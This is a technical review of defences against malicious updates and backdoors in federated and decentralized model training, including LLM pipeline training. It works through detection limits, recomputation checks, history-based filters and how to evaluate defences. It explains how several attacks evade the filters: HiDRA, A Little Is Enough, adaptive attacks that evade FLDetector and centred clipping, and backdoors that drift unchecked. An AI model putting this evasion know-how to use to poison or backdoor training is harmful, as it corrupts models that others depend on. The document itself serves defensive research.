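| 1 | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 24% | 29% |
| 5 | 11% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.3% |

After ten messages, the bound no longer rules out perfect detection. Real detection improves more slowly, but by round 50 the filter is almost certain to expose an attacker who makes the same change in every round. The 32% bound holds for a whole training run only if the privacy limit of 0.1 bit also covers the whole run, which requires more noise in each message.

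### The Delft experiment

Palanciyan tested the conflict between privacy and detection on 20 nodes, two of them malicious, that trained a digit classifier without a central coordinator. Each node used a threshold based on the median and MAD to flag outlying messages from its neighbours. The false alarm rate was the share of links between honest nodes on which one node flagged the other in most of its recent checks. The misdetection rate was the share of links from honest to malicious nodes on which the honest node failed to do so.

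The nodes used one of three privacy methods. They added Gaussian noise, added random masks that cancel out in the sum, or used subspace perturbation, which confines the noise to components that do not affect the final average. Palanciyan presents the two error rates as heat maps and describes the main patterns:

| Condition | Gaussian noise | Cancelling masks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | False alarms rare at low noise, then rising quickly | Many false alarms throughout |
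| Random values in place of updates | Both error rates rise with noise | Both rates high at first |
| A Little Is Enough, reversed updates or flipped labels | Many false alarms at most noise levels, many missed attacks at low noise | Many false alarms, few missed attacks |

The results without an attack are the clearest evidence that privacy noise makes a detector less reliable. The last row fits the theory less well, because with Gaussian noise the detector missed many attackers at low noise levels, where the privacy bound is weakest. Those misses must have had another cause, such as attacks that stayed close to honest updates or a detector that measured the wrong thing. The low misdetection rate with masks doesn't show that the detector worked, because a detector that flags nearly everyone will also flag the attackers.

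With the most Gaussian noise, test accuracy was 92.2% with no attack and under four of the five attacks. Cancelling masks gave the same accuracy in four of the six conditions. Noise that large would ruin any model that averaged it in, so the nodes had probably rejected almost all of their neighbours and trained alone. An operator who looked only at accuracy could easily miss that collaboration had stopped.

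A smaller simulation in the thesis supports the point about repeated messages. Fifty nodes tried to agree on the average of their private numbers, which were mostly near 25, while one corrupt node used 10,000. More noise made detection slower. At the highest noise level, honest nodes eventually identified the corrupt node with one averaging algorithm but not with another.

### What perfect scores mean

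Some papers nevertheless report perfect detection. This is possible when the tested attacks hardly overlap with honest behaviour, as with the non-adaptive attackers that SplitOut caught.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studies a different threat, in which a malicious server manipulates the model to extract clients' private data. Its detectors caught every attack in some tests, which the paper attributes partly to the attacks putting the model into highly improbable configurations. Those perfect scores show that the detectors work against the attacks tested, but a new attack could produce a much less unusual model that they might miss.

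Other systems achieve high scores by giving the detector more information. *Position*, by Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), describes a "100% detection strategy" for pipeline training, in which each machine holds a few layers of a large model and passes its results to the next machine. The strategy repeats the work and checks whether the answers match, rather than looking for outliers.

### Recomputing the work

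An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), explains the method:

1. Each machine stores a copy of the previous machine's layers as well as its own.
2. It receives both the input and the output of the previous machine's calculation.
3. It runs the input through its copy and raises an alarm if the result differs from the output it received.
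4. A separate connection from the machine two places back confirms that the input is genuine.

When one machine raises an alarm about another, either could be lying. The system can't tell which, so it skips both for that step. If two neighbouring machines collude, the second can stay silent about the first one's false result.

In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model learned from scientific abstracts while attackers reversed the sign of a machine's output in half of the training steps. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 35 without an attack, 185 with one, and 19 with the defence. The defended model probably did better than the clean one because skipping layers reduced overfitting. The researchers had turned off dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly disabling parts of a network, because it would have made the copies disagree.

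In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) estimate that repeating all the work takes half of a system's computing resources. They propose a method that needs less computation, in which trusted machines compare each worker's output with a running average and flag unusual differences. It reached F1 scores above 90% and worked in training runs with up to 176 workers and four billion parameters. Across more than 75 attack setups, it caught the most damaging attacks more often than the weak ones. The method is still a statistical filter, so the arguments about overlap and choice apply to it.

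Checking a random sample of the work takes less computation than repeating all of it. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for volunteers who train a model on public data. Everyone knows which examples each volunteer should use, so anyone can reproduce a volunteer's gradient. Volunteers first publish a short digital fingerprint of their gradients. A random draw that nobody can predict or control then selects some volunteers to check others. If a checker reports a mismatch, all the other volunteers repeat the calculation and ban either the checker or the volunteer being checked, depending on who was wrong.

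Suppose ten of 100 volunteers are malicious and five volunteers act as checkers in each step. The checks use about 5% of the group's computing power, and a malicious volunteer has about a 4.5% chance per step of being checked by an honest volunteer. Its chance of avoiding detection is 79% if it sends five bad gradients, but only 10% if it sends 50. Dolatabadi and colleagues object that some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore also clip the gradients, which limits the damage an attacker can do before a check catches it.

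| Method | Extra computing | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every calculation | About half of all resources | False results from colluding neighbours |
| Repeat a random sample | In proportion to the sample | Short attacks |
| Compare with a running average | Little | Weak attacks |

### Which limits recomputation removes

Honest updates overlap with malicious ones mainly because the coordinator doesn't know each client's data and random choices. A checker who knows both can calculate the one correct update for each client, so natural variation between clients no longer hides malicious ones.

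Even a checker that recomputes the work must allow for small rounding differences between machines. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes having a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, check the work of an untrusted graphics chip. The protected area recomputes gradients for a secret random selection of steps and stops training if a difference exceeds a set tolerance. It also keeps a running total of the smaller differences it accepts, since these could add up.

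This is still a ball around a reference point, but the centre is the correct answer for that client and the radius only has to cover numerical error. The argument from choice still applies because the ball contains some wrong answers, but an attacker has far less room than in a ball that has to include every honest client's update.

A trusted checker also removes the need for an honest majority, since it doesn't have to compare clients with one another. Gorbunov and colleagues have no such checker, so they assume that fewer than half of the volunteers are malicious. The checker can also handle privacy noise if it knows the random numbers used to generate the noise and can repeat that step too.

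The main difficulty in federated learning is access to the data. Volunteers who train on a public dataset can check one another's updates, but a hospital joins a federated system because it doesn't want to share its records. A protected processor inside the hospital could do the checking without revealing the records, but every client would then need suitable hardware, and the coordinator would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

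### Correct work on poisoned data

A client that trains correctly on deliberately mislabelled data passes every recomputation check, because recomputing the update from that data gives the same result. The pipeline defences avoid this problem by assuming that attackers cannot control the machines that supply the data and labels (Lu and colleagues) or that honest workers run the first and last layers (Dolatabadi and colleagues). But in federated learning, every client supplies its own data and labels.

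Recomputation still forces attackers to act only through their data, and Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that no dataset can produce certain updates. But *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves that this restriction can make no difference to the final model. The theorem covers systems in which each user also learns a personal model, and it requires convex losses, which have no separate local minima. If an attacker could steer the shared model to a target by sending arbitrary gradients that eventually converge, a suitable dataset can also bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes.

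In an experiment with handwritten digits, one user tried to make a simple classifier read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The user succeeded with 2,000 data points, even though ten honest users supplied 60,000 correctly labelled ones. The system used a squared penalty to keep personal models close to the shared one, which gave a distant model a very strong influence on the shared model. With an unsquared penalty, which limits each user's influence, the corresponding gradient attack failed.

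Deep networks generally don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, although the result can apply when only the last layer is trained. For a full network, recomputation probably makes an attacker's task harder, but nobody has shown that it makes poisoning harmless. Digital signatures, which the same paper recommends, can prove which client supplied the data but not that the labels are correct.

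## How much harm accepted updates can do, and how watching several rounds reduces it

Every usable filter accepts some malicious updates, so a coordinator needs to know how far they can move the model. Accepting only updates inside a ball limits the movement in any single round. Small movements can still add up over many rounds, and to limit the total, the coordinator must keep some record of what each client sent before.

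### The limit for one round

Suppose the coordinator averages the accepted updates and a share e of them is malicious. The result differs from the mean of the accepted honest updates by e times the gap between the malicious mean and the honest mean. Every accepted malicious update lies within R of the centre c, so their mean does too. The gap is therefore at most R plus the distance from c to the honest mean:

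shift ≤ e × (R + ‖c − honest mean‖)

This holds for any attack and any number of parameters. With R = 1.0, a centre that is 0.1 off and 10% malicious updates, attackers can shift the average by at most 0.11. If honest updates typically lie 0.99 from their mean, nearly all of them fit inside this ball. The average of 100 honest updates has a random error of about 0.1, so attackers can move the average about as far as sampling noise does.

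That comparison makes the filter look better than it is, because in a model with a million parameters the sampling noise spreads over a million directions and amounts to only about 0.0001 along any one of them. The attackers can put their whole 0.11 into one direction. If the honest updates share a common part of length 0.1, an opposite push of 0.11 cancels it and slightly reverses training. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an existing attack with this aim. The attack is designed to give the combined update a negative inner product with the honest gradient, because training reliably lowers the loss only while that product is positive.

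The limit depends on e, the malicious share of accepted updates, so rejecting honest updates raises it. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the filter rejects half of the honest ones but none of the malicious ones, e rises from 10% to 18% and the limit rises from 0.11 to 0.20. Those rejections can also shift the mean of the accepted honest updates, which the formula does not account for. If the coordinator weights clients by their number of examples, e is the malicious share of the total weight, and an attacker can increase it by overstating how much data it has.

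Only updates without noise can reach the limit. By the earlier shell calculation, attackers who add noise like that of honest clients can each shift their updates by about 0.065, which moves the average by 0.0065 when attackers are 10% of the clients.

### Clipping or rejecting

The same limit applies to clipping, except that e is the malicious share of all clients, because clipping rejects none of them. Attackers therefore cannot increase their influence by getting honest clients rejected, but they can reach the maximum without knowing R, because any very long update is clipped to the boundary.

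Clipping usually does less damage than rejection when honest updates have a long tail on one side. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses the example of a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for values above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median about 1.26. Suppose there are no attackers and the coordinator puts a ball of radius 1.5 around the median. Rejection discards 4.8% of the honest values and gives an average of 1.37. Clipping gives 1.43, about half the error. More clients would not reduce either error, because both come from cutting off one tail.

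Such errors can determine what a model learns. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on data in which half of the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Even with no attackers, the classifier learned only the two most common of the ten classes when updates were combined using Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

### Filters that look for a direction

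A ball that accepts honest updates needs a radius of about σ√d, so its limit on the shift is about eσ√d and grows with the model. Spectral filters, which come from robust statistics, can in principle avoid that growth. They look for the direction in which the updates vary most:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the remaining updates and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is below a threshold, stop and average the remaining updates.
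3. Otherwise, measure how far each update lies from the mean along that direction. Remove each one with a probability proportional to this distance, so that the furthest always goes.
4. Repeat, up to 2en times for n clients.

According to *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), the threshold is usually between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times the largest honest variance.

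The method works because attackers cannot move the mean without adding variance. If a share e of the updates is malicious, those updates must lie about δ/e from the honest mean to shift the overall mean by δ, which adds about δ²/e to the variance in that direction. If the filter allows a variance of 9σ², δ can be at most about 3σ√e. With σ = 0.001 and 10% malicious clients, this limit is 0.00095, about a hundredth of the shift the ball allows.

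Finding the direction exactly takes on the order of d³ operations, which is impractical for a neural network, so implementations split each update into chunks and filter each chunk separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) describes HiDRA, an attack that exploits this by staying just under the threshold in every chunk. With 1,000 chunks of 1,000 parameters, a shift of 0.00095 in each chunk produces an overall shift of 0.03. In several experiments with 20% malicious updates, HiDRA reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had lowered it by less than 5%.

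Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, removed the need for chunks. Their filter, RandEigen, projects the updates onto a small number of random directions and searches for the largest variance there. It stops when that variance settles, not at a fixed threshold, so attackers have no known threshold to stay under. RandEigen countered all ten attacks in the tests, including HiDRA, and lowered accuracy by at most 2% when nobody attacked. With more than 8,000 parameters, it ran over 300 times faster than the older filter.

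The proved limit on the bias is much looser than these results. It is √20 × (2/e + 2) times σ, where e is the fraction of clients that are malicious and σ is the standard deviation of honest updates in the direction where they vary most. This limit does not depend on d, but it gets looser as e shrinks. With 5% malicious clients it is 188σ, or 0.19 in the million-parameter example, compared with 0.05 for the ball. At that fraction, the proved limit is tighter than the ball's only above about 14 million parameters.

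### Why spectral filters need so many clients

A spectral filter has to estimate variances from the updates it receives, and a round rarely contains enough of them. Su and Xu (2019), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, give the error in terms of the variance measured across the honest clients, which can be far larger than the true variance. For Gaussian noise with equal variances, the largest measured value is about

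σ² × (1 + √(d/n))².

With 100 clients and a million parameters, that is about 10,000σ². Honest updates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each creates its own direction of apparently high variance. Using 10,000σ² in the earlier calculation raises the limit from 0.00095 to about 0.096, almost the same as the ball's. A round would need a million clients to get even within a factor of four of the true variance. Su and Xu's main theorem also requires on the order of d² training examples in total, or a trillion for this model.

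A spectral filter can still help in a small round, because colluding attackers shift their updates in the same direction, while the noise in honest updates is spread across many directions. Suppose ten of 100 clients send the mean plus the same shift, with no noise. Their shared direction stands out from the honest noise once the shift exceeds about a third, so they can move the average by only about 0.03 undetected, compared with 0.1 for the ball. This improvement is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold one the theory predicts for huge numbers of clients.

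*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) combines the idea with a small trusted dataset. After some filtering, the coordinator uses the trusted data only for the few directions in which the clients' updates still vary suspiciously, and the clients' average for the rest. In the running example, a reference update as noisy as a single client's has an error of 1.0, but only about 0.003 of that falls in any ten chosen directions. The method can handle a malicious majority as long as the attackers don't know the trusted data. Attackers who knew it could mirror half of the honest updates around the trusted mean, and the coordinator could not tell which half was real.

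### Small pushes that add up

Over 100 rounds, the constant shift of 0.11 grows 100-fold, to 11. The independent sampling noise of 0.1 grows only tenfold, to 1.0, because much of it cancels.

A Little Is Enough, the attack that got past the peer-to-peer filter of Abed and colleagues, relies on this difference. Özfatura and colleagues explain that the attackers move each entry away from the honest mean, but leave enough honest clients further out that the attackers look like part of the majority. With ten malicious clients among 50, this allows a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations per entry. In the million-parameter example, each malicious update is then 0.25 from the honest mean, deep inside the ball, and the average shifts by 0.05. The random error of the 40 honest clients' average is about 0.16, so the attack is hard to see in one round. After 100 rounds, the shift in the average has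 grown to 5, while the random error has grown to only 1.6.

Attackers have to keep pushing the model in the same direction to get this effect. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because their malicious updates changed direction between rounds. The paper's attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the direction consistent and adjusts the size of the updates as training proceeds.

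Honest updates also limit the drift by pulling the model back toward the minimum of the loss. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½kx², where x is the distance from the minimum and k measures how steeply the loss curves. The honest gradient is then kx. A constant malicious push of size b moves the model until the two cancel at x = b/k, where the loss is b²/(2k) above its minimum. The model therefore drifts further when the loss is flatter.

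Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule without memory can avoid this kind of damage. If swapping the clients' names in every round would not change a rule's result, attackers can keep the loss too high by an amount on the order of eV/k, however long training continues. Here V is the average squared distance of an honest gradient from its mean. Medians, trimmed means, Krum and a ball fitted afresh each round are all rules of this kind.

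A coordinator can do better only if it can recognise returning clients. If different clients can be malicious in every round, the same proof also applies to rules that use information from earlier rounds. Registering the participants solves the recognition problem for a group of hospitals, but it helps less with millions of phones, each of which may take part only a few times.

### The safeguard filter

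Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turned this memory into a filter, SafeguardSGD. It applies the ball to sums of updates instead of single ones:

1. Add each client's update to a running total for that client. Restart all totals at the end of a fixed window of rounds.
2. Choose as the centre any client's total that has more than half of all clients within a distance t of it.
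3. Remove every client whose total is more than 2t from the centre.
4. Average the current updates of the clients that were still in the system at the start of the round.

The factor of two in step 3 protects honest clients. If t is at least the distance between any two honest totals, the centre lies within t of at least one honest total, which lies within t of every other honest total. Every honest total is therefore within 2t of the centre, even if the centre belongs to an attacker.

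Suppose a malicious client in the million-parameter example sends the honest mean plus a constant deviation of 0.2 every round. In any single round, its update is much closer to the mean than any honest client's. Over 100 rounds, its deviation adds up to 20, while an honest client's noise adds up to about 10. A ball of radius 10 around the mean of the honest clients' totals therefore accepts the honest clients and rejects the attacker. The largest constant deviation that fits inside this ball is 0.1 per round, compared with 1.0 for a filter that uses one round at a time.

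The actual rule is less strict, because its centre includes one client's noise and its radius is doubled. With t set to 14.1, the typical distance between two honest totals, an attacker can accumulate a deviation of about 26 over a 100-round window. Detecting a deviation of 0.2 per round would take a window of about 175 rounds. A coordinator could use a tighter radius, but would lose the guarantee for honest clients.

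SafeguardSGD uses both a short and a long window of rounds. The short window is enough to prove that training reaches a point where the loss is almost flat. The long window helps prove that this point is close to a local minimum and not a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some direction. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is proportional to e² + 1/n, where e is the fraction of attackers and n is the number of clients. For 100 clients, 10% attackers double the number of rounds compared with no attackers, and 40% attackers multiply it by 17. With high probability, the filter never removes an honest client.

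Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious. Training on the honest clients alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The last column shows the best result among the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum and Zeno, which scores gradients on a small sample of data.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Best older rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 91.8% | 33.4% |
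| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 59.7% |
| Flipped labels | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| Reversed and scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 74.5% |
| Reversed and scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 33.4% |

The last two attacks were designed against SafeguardSGD. At a scale of 0.6, the filter caught no attackers and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. At 0.7, it caught some attackers in some runs, and accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-100, the 0.6 version did more damage, with accuracy at 60%, compared with 66% to 69% under attacks not tailored to the filter. The experimenters set the thresholds by first running the task on an honest client, which a coordinator without trusted data cannot do.

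Karimireddy and colleagues point out that removing clients permanently is risky if a threshold is wrong. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tried readmitting all clients at regular intervals, and the filter still withstood the A Little Is Enough attack. Readmission gives clients with temporary faults another chance, but it also lets attackers do more harm before they are removed again. Memory is also a practical limit, since storing two totals for each of 100 clients takes about 800 megabytes for a model with a million parameters and 800 gigabytes for one with a billion.

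### Honest differences add up too

The theory behind SafeguardSGD assumes that all honest clients have the same expected gradient. Suppose instead one honest hospital's expected update lies 0.5 from the mean because its patients are different. Over 100 rounds, this difference adds up to 50, and the hospital's total lies about 51 from the centre. The filter therefore treats the honest hospital as a worse attacker than the real attacker with a deviation of 0.2.

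A radius of 51 would keep the hospital, but it would also let a noise-free attacker deviate by 0.51 in every round. A longer window hardly helps, because it removes noise but cannot distinguish a persistent honest difference from a persistent attack. After 10,000 rounds, the radius needed to keep the hospital would still allow a deviation of about 0.5 per round. If all clients had identical data, the limit would fall to 0.01.

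One compromise is to reduce a client's weight instead of removing it. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* describes a defence, MUD-HoG, that keeps the average of each client's last few updates and the sum of all its past ones. It uses the average to find clients that reverse their updates or add noise, and the sum to find those that flip labels. Clients that seem honest but have poor data stay in training with a lower weight, since they may hold examples of rare classes. In tests with uneven data and attackers that did not adapt to the defence, MUD-HoG lost only about 1% accuracy when up to 47.5% of clients were malicious.

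### Letting clients smooth their own updates

Karimireddy and colleagues get a similar benefit without making the coordinator store totals. Each honest client sends its momentum, a running average that gives weight β to its previous momentum and 1 − β to its new gradient. With β = 0.9, independent noise shrinks to about 23% of its size, while a constant push does not shrink. A ball around the smoothed updates can therefore have less than a quarter of the radius, which reduces the limit on the attackers' shift by the same factor.

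The coordinator then clips each client's momentum towards a centre, such as the previous round's result. This method, called centred clipping, doesn't require comparing pairs of clients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if clients' data have the same distribution, momentum makes training converge with any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness.

Using the previous result as the centre creates a new weakness. A client that knows the learning rate can work out that result from the change in the model, then place its next update close enough to the centre to avoid clipping. Özfatura and colleagues built an attack that positions its updates around this centre and pushes at an angle to it. The attack lowered accuracy by up to 33% in image classification and also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

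### How attackers can drag a moving centre

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a hypersphere whose centre moves with the data it accepts. They applied it to network security, where a detector has to keep learning because normal traffic changes over time. Each request that falls inside the hypersphere, which has radius r, is included in the average that defines the centre.

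An attacker wants the detector to accept a point that currently lies outside the ball of radius r. The best strategy is to send points on the boundary in the direction of that target. The detector accepts each one, which moves the centre slightly towards the target and lets the attacker place the next point a little further out. If the centre is the average of n points, each malicious point moves it by r/n.

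How quickly this works depends on what the detector forgets. If it keeps every point, the average becomes harder to move, and i malicious points can shift the centre by at most r × ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps the weight of the past fixed at n points, the shift is r × i/n. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs:

| Movement of the centre | Everything kept | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 points | 1,000 points |
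| 3 radii | 19,086 points | 3,000 points |
| 5 radii | 147,413 points | 5,000 points |

Keeping every point is safer but prevents the detector from following real changes, which federated training produces constantly. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point nearest to each new one. The attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points sent, and was faster in higher dimensions.

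These figures apply when only the attacker sends data. If a share v of the points is malicious and the detector accepts all honest points, the honest points pull the centre back. On average, the centre then moves at most v/(1 − v) radii, however long the attacker keeps sending points. This limit is 0.11 radii when 10% of the points are malicious and 0.67 when 40% are.

Once the centre has moved, however, the detector may start rejecting honest points. The pull back then weakens and the centre moves faster. Kloft and Laskov's solution is to watch the false positive rate, stop learning if it exceeds a limit a, and return to an earlier safe state. The average movement then stays below

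(v + a(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − a)) radii.

With 10% malicious points and a limit of 0.5% on false positives, this is 0.117 radii.

They checked the analysis on recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of real exploit. The attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on how far the exploit lay outside the ball. For one exploit, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

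The false positive check matters even more for large models. In the million-parameter example, honest updates lie so close to the boundary that moving the centre by only 0.065 makes the filter reject half of them. Without the check, colluding clients making up a little over 6% of the total could move the centre that far, and honest clients would then steadily lose their influence on it. The coordinator can easily notice the attack if it has known honest updates to test, because the filter will reject many of them. It should also keep a copy of an earlier centre to return to.

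### Harm that distance does not measure

All these limits restrict how far the parameters move, but changes of the same length can affect the model's predictions very differently. Suppose the score that decides between "car" and "bird" for one picture changes by 0.1 for every unit change in any of a million parameters. A random change of length 0.1 typically moves the score by 0.01, but a change of the same length moves it by 10 if an attacker chooses the sign of every entry to favour "bird".

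An update's distance can also make it seem more harmful than it is. In the SafeguardSGD tests, the filter caught none of the four clients with flipped labels and none of those that sent old gradients, but the model lost almost no accuracy.

Backdoors are harder to limit because training on honest data may not reverse them. For example, a parameter may matter only when a picture contains the attacker's trigger. Honest clients have no such pictures, so changing the parameter does not affect their loss, and their gradients do not push it back. In the earlier formula, k is zero in that direction and the drift never stops. Ten attackers among 100 clients could each push the parameter by 0.1 per round, which even the tighter ball around 100-round totals accepts. The average would move by 0.01 per round in the parameter that controls the backdoor, and by 1.0 over 100 rounds.

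An attacker may need even less than that. The backdoored client that Li and colleagues studied sent slightly shorter updates than most honest clients did. Lee and colleagues warn that limiting the bias in each step is not a complete defence, because an attack could reach its goal without biasing any step very much. Karimireddy and colleagues exclude backdoors from their guarantees and call them an open problem.

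## Testing the filter and running it in a real system

A filter that works in a published experiment can fail on other data, or against an attacker who has read the paper. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that many used easy tests. About 30% tested only on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. About half gave every client the same mix of data, and about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels.

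A more demanding test adds the difficulties in order:

1. Train without attackers and record how often the filter rejects each client.
2. Add known attacks, each at several strengths.
3. Add an attacker who knows the filter.
4. Repeat with milder and more severe data skew.
5. Raise the share of attackers until the filter fails.
6. In every run, measure the final model's accuracy and backdoor behaviour as well as the detection rates.

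Each attacked run also needs a matching run with plain averaging. Khan and colleagues attacked a language model trained on Stack Overflow posts with about 300,000 clients. When fewer than 2% of the clients were malicious, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging, so any filter would have looked successful.

### Runs without attackers

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, measures false positives in rounds that contain no malicious clients. It also trains a model from scratch with the defence on and no attack, which shows how much the defence alone lowers accuracy.

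An average false positive rate can hide a few clients whose honest updates are rejected most of the time. FedMAST, the filter in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, rejected 13.5% of honest updates across six backdoor experiments, but the rate was 69.2% for five clients and about 10% for the rest. In a run with more skewed data, it rejected updates from five clients 83% of the time, although their mix of labels looked ordinary. A coordinator therefore can't predict from label counts which clients will be rejected most often, and has to measure the rate for each client.

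Measuring how often the filter rejects each client takes a long run. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, each client appears only about 20 times in 200 rounds. A client that the filter rejects 10% of the time still has a 12% chance of never being rejected in that time.

### Known attacks and easy data

A defense's test results can depend heavily on the dataset. With 20% of clients malicious, Khan and colleagues found that the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. They also tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update and measures how far the actual update is from the prediction. It made no errors on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. On FEMNIST, which contains characters from thousands of real writers, it flagged no clients, so it missed every attacker.

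*FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) reports that its filter misclassifies fewer than 1% of honest clients, even when there is no attack. But the paper tests the filter on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two datasets on which FLDetector was perfect.

Slow training can also make a defence look more necessary than it is, because it gives attackers more time. In about 40% of the surveyed papers, clients sent a single gradient per round instead of training for longer. On MNIST, one attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 such rounds, but only from 98% to 96% over 50 rounds of federated averaging.

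A filter can go from catching almost no malicious updates to catching almost all of them when an attack doubles in size, as happened in the noise tests of Abed and colleagues. A test at only one attack strength could therefore show either result. Strengths that put updates just inside the filter's radius are the most informative to test, because those updates pass and may still do harm.

The filter needs a separate test at the start of training. FedMAST's main experiments began with records from 50 attack-free rounds. When attackers were present from the first round and the filter had no such records, it accepted their updates for two rounds, and the backdoor worked on about 20% of triggered images. The filter then rejected all 98 later malicious updates.

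### An attacker who knows the filter

Khan and colleagues designed an attack to evade FLDetector. The attacker makes the same prediction as the server, measures how far off such predictions usually are, and adds a harmful change of about that size. With 20% of clients malicious and ordinary federated averaging, FLDetector missed every attacker on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and two thirds of them on CIFAR-10. With single-gradient training on MNIST, it missed every attacker and rejected 45% of the honest clients.

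Some design mistakes show up only in tests with adaptive attackers. Aljumaily and colleagues tried replacing the reference from their root dataset with the previous round's result. Without attackers, the score fell only from 0.701 to 0.670. When adaptive attackers controlled two of the ten sites, they steered the reference until the filter rejected 85% of honest updates. The score fell to 0.012, compared with 0.677 when the filter used the root dataset.

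*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* tests its filter, FedMAST, against an adaptive attack. The attackers put the backdoor in the few layers that matter most to it, add noise to the other layers, and match the length and direction of typical honest updates. The backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time under plain averaging and 0.95% of the time under FedMAST. However, many other papers assume attackers with full knowledge, while these attackers had to estimate honest updates from models they trained themselves and could not see the filter's thresholds or records. It is also better for someone other than the filter's designer to write the adaptive attack, since the designer has little to gain from breaking the filter.

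### More skew and more attackers

Tests described as "non-IID" can differ greatly. One common method sorts clients into groups, one per class, and gives each group extra examples of its class, so clients in the same group have nearly identical data. The Dirichlet method gives every client a different data distribution. Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, with an attack on the trimmed mean. From the mildest to the most severe skew, accuracy fell from 84% to 75% with groups and from 80% to 59% with the Dirichlet method.

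FedMAST kept backdoor success near 2% at Dirichlet values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but that rate alone doesn't show how many honest updates it rejected. It rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates overall, and 82% to 93% of those from the five worst-affected clients.

The share of attackers should rise past the point where the filter is supposed to work. Here are FedMAST's results for one attack, with ten clients in each round:

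| Malicious clients | Average backdoor success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 8.2% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed near 96% throughout. With five attackers, backdoor success had reached 14.3% by the final round and might have kept rising.

Many tests put a fixed number of attackers in every round, which can be unrealistic when the coordinator samples clients at random. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers 100 clients with ten chosen per round, where an adversary would need to control about 70 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. In the paper's more realistic tests, several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. A fixed number is still right for a consortium of hospitals, where every hospital takes part in every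 round.

### Judging the final model

A backdoor can be strong for most of training and weak in the last round, or the reverse. *BackFed* therefore records the backdoor's average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and its highest success rate in any round. It also counts how many rounds the success rate stays above 50% after the attack stops. The test images should exclude any that belong to the attacker's target class. Otherwise, a clean model that classifies every image correctly would show a 10% backdoor success rate in a balanced ten-class test.

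Only 4% of the surveyed papers reported accuracy for individual clients. When Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, overall accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%.

Repeating the whole run also matters, because results can vary widely. In the oilfield experiments, a backdoor against Multi-Krum succeeded completely in some of the ten runs and hardly at all in the others, a split that isn't visible in the average success rate of about 40%. If each outcome is equally likely, someone who did only three runs would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing the backdoor fail in all of them.

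### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a filter catches all the malicious updates in n independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a chance of at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For n = 200, this is 1.49%. No misses in 200 trials is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of about 1.5%. If ten attackers each sent 100 updates, about 15 would get through.

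| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 200 trials raises the limit to about 2.4%. The same formula applies to false positives.

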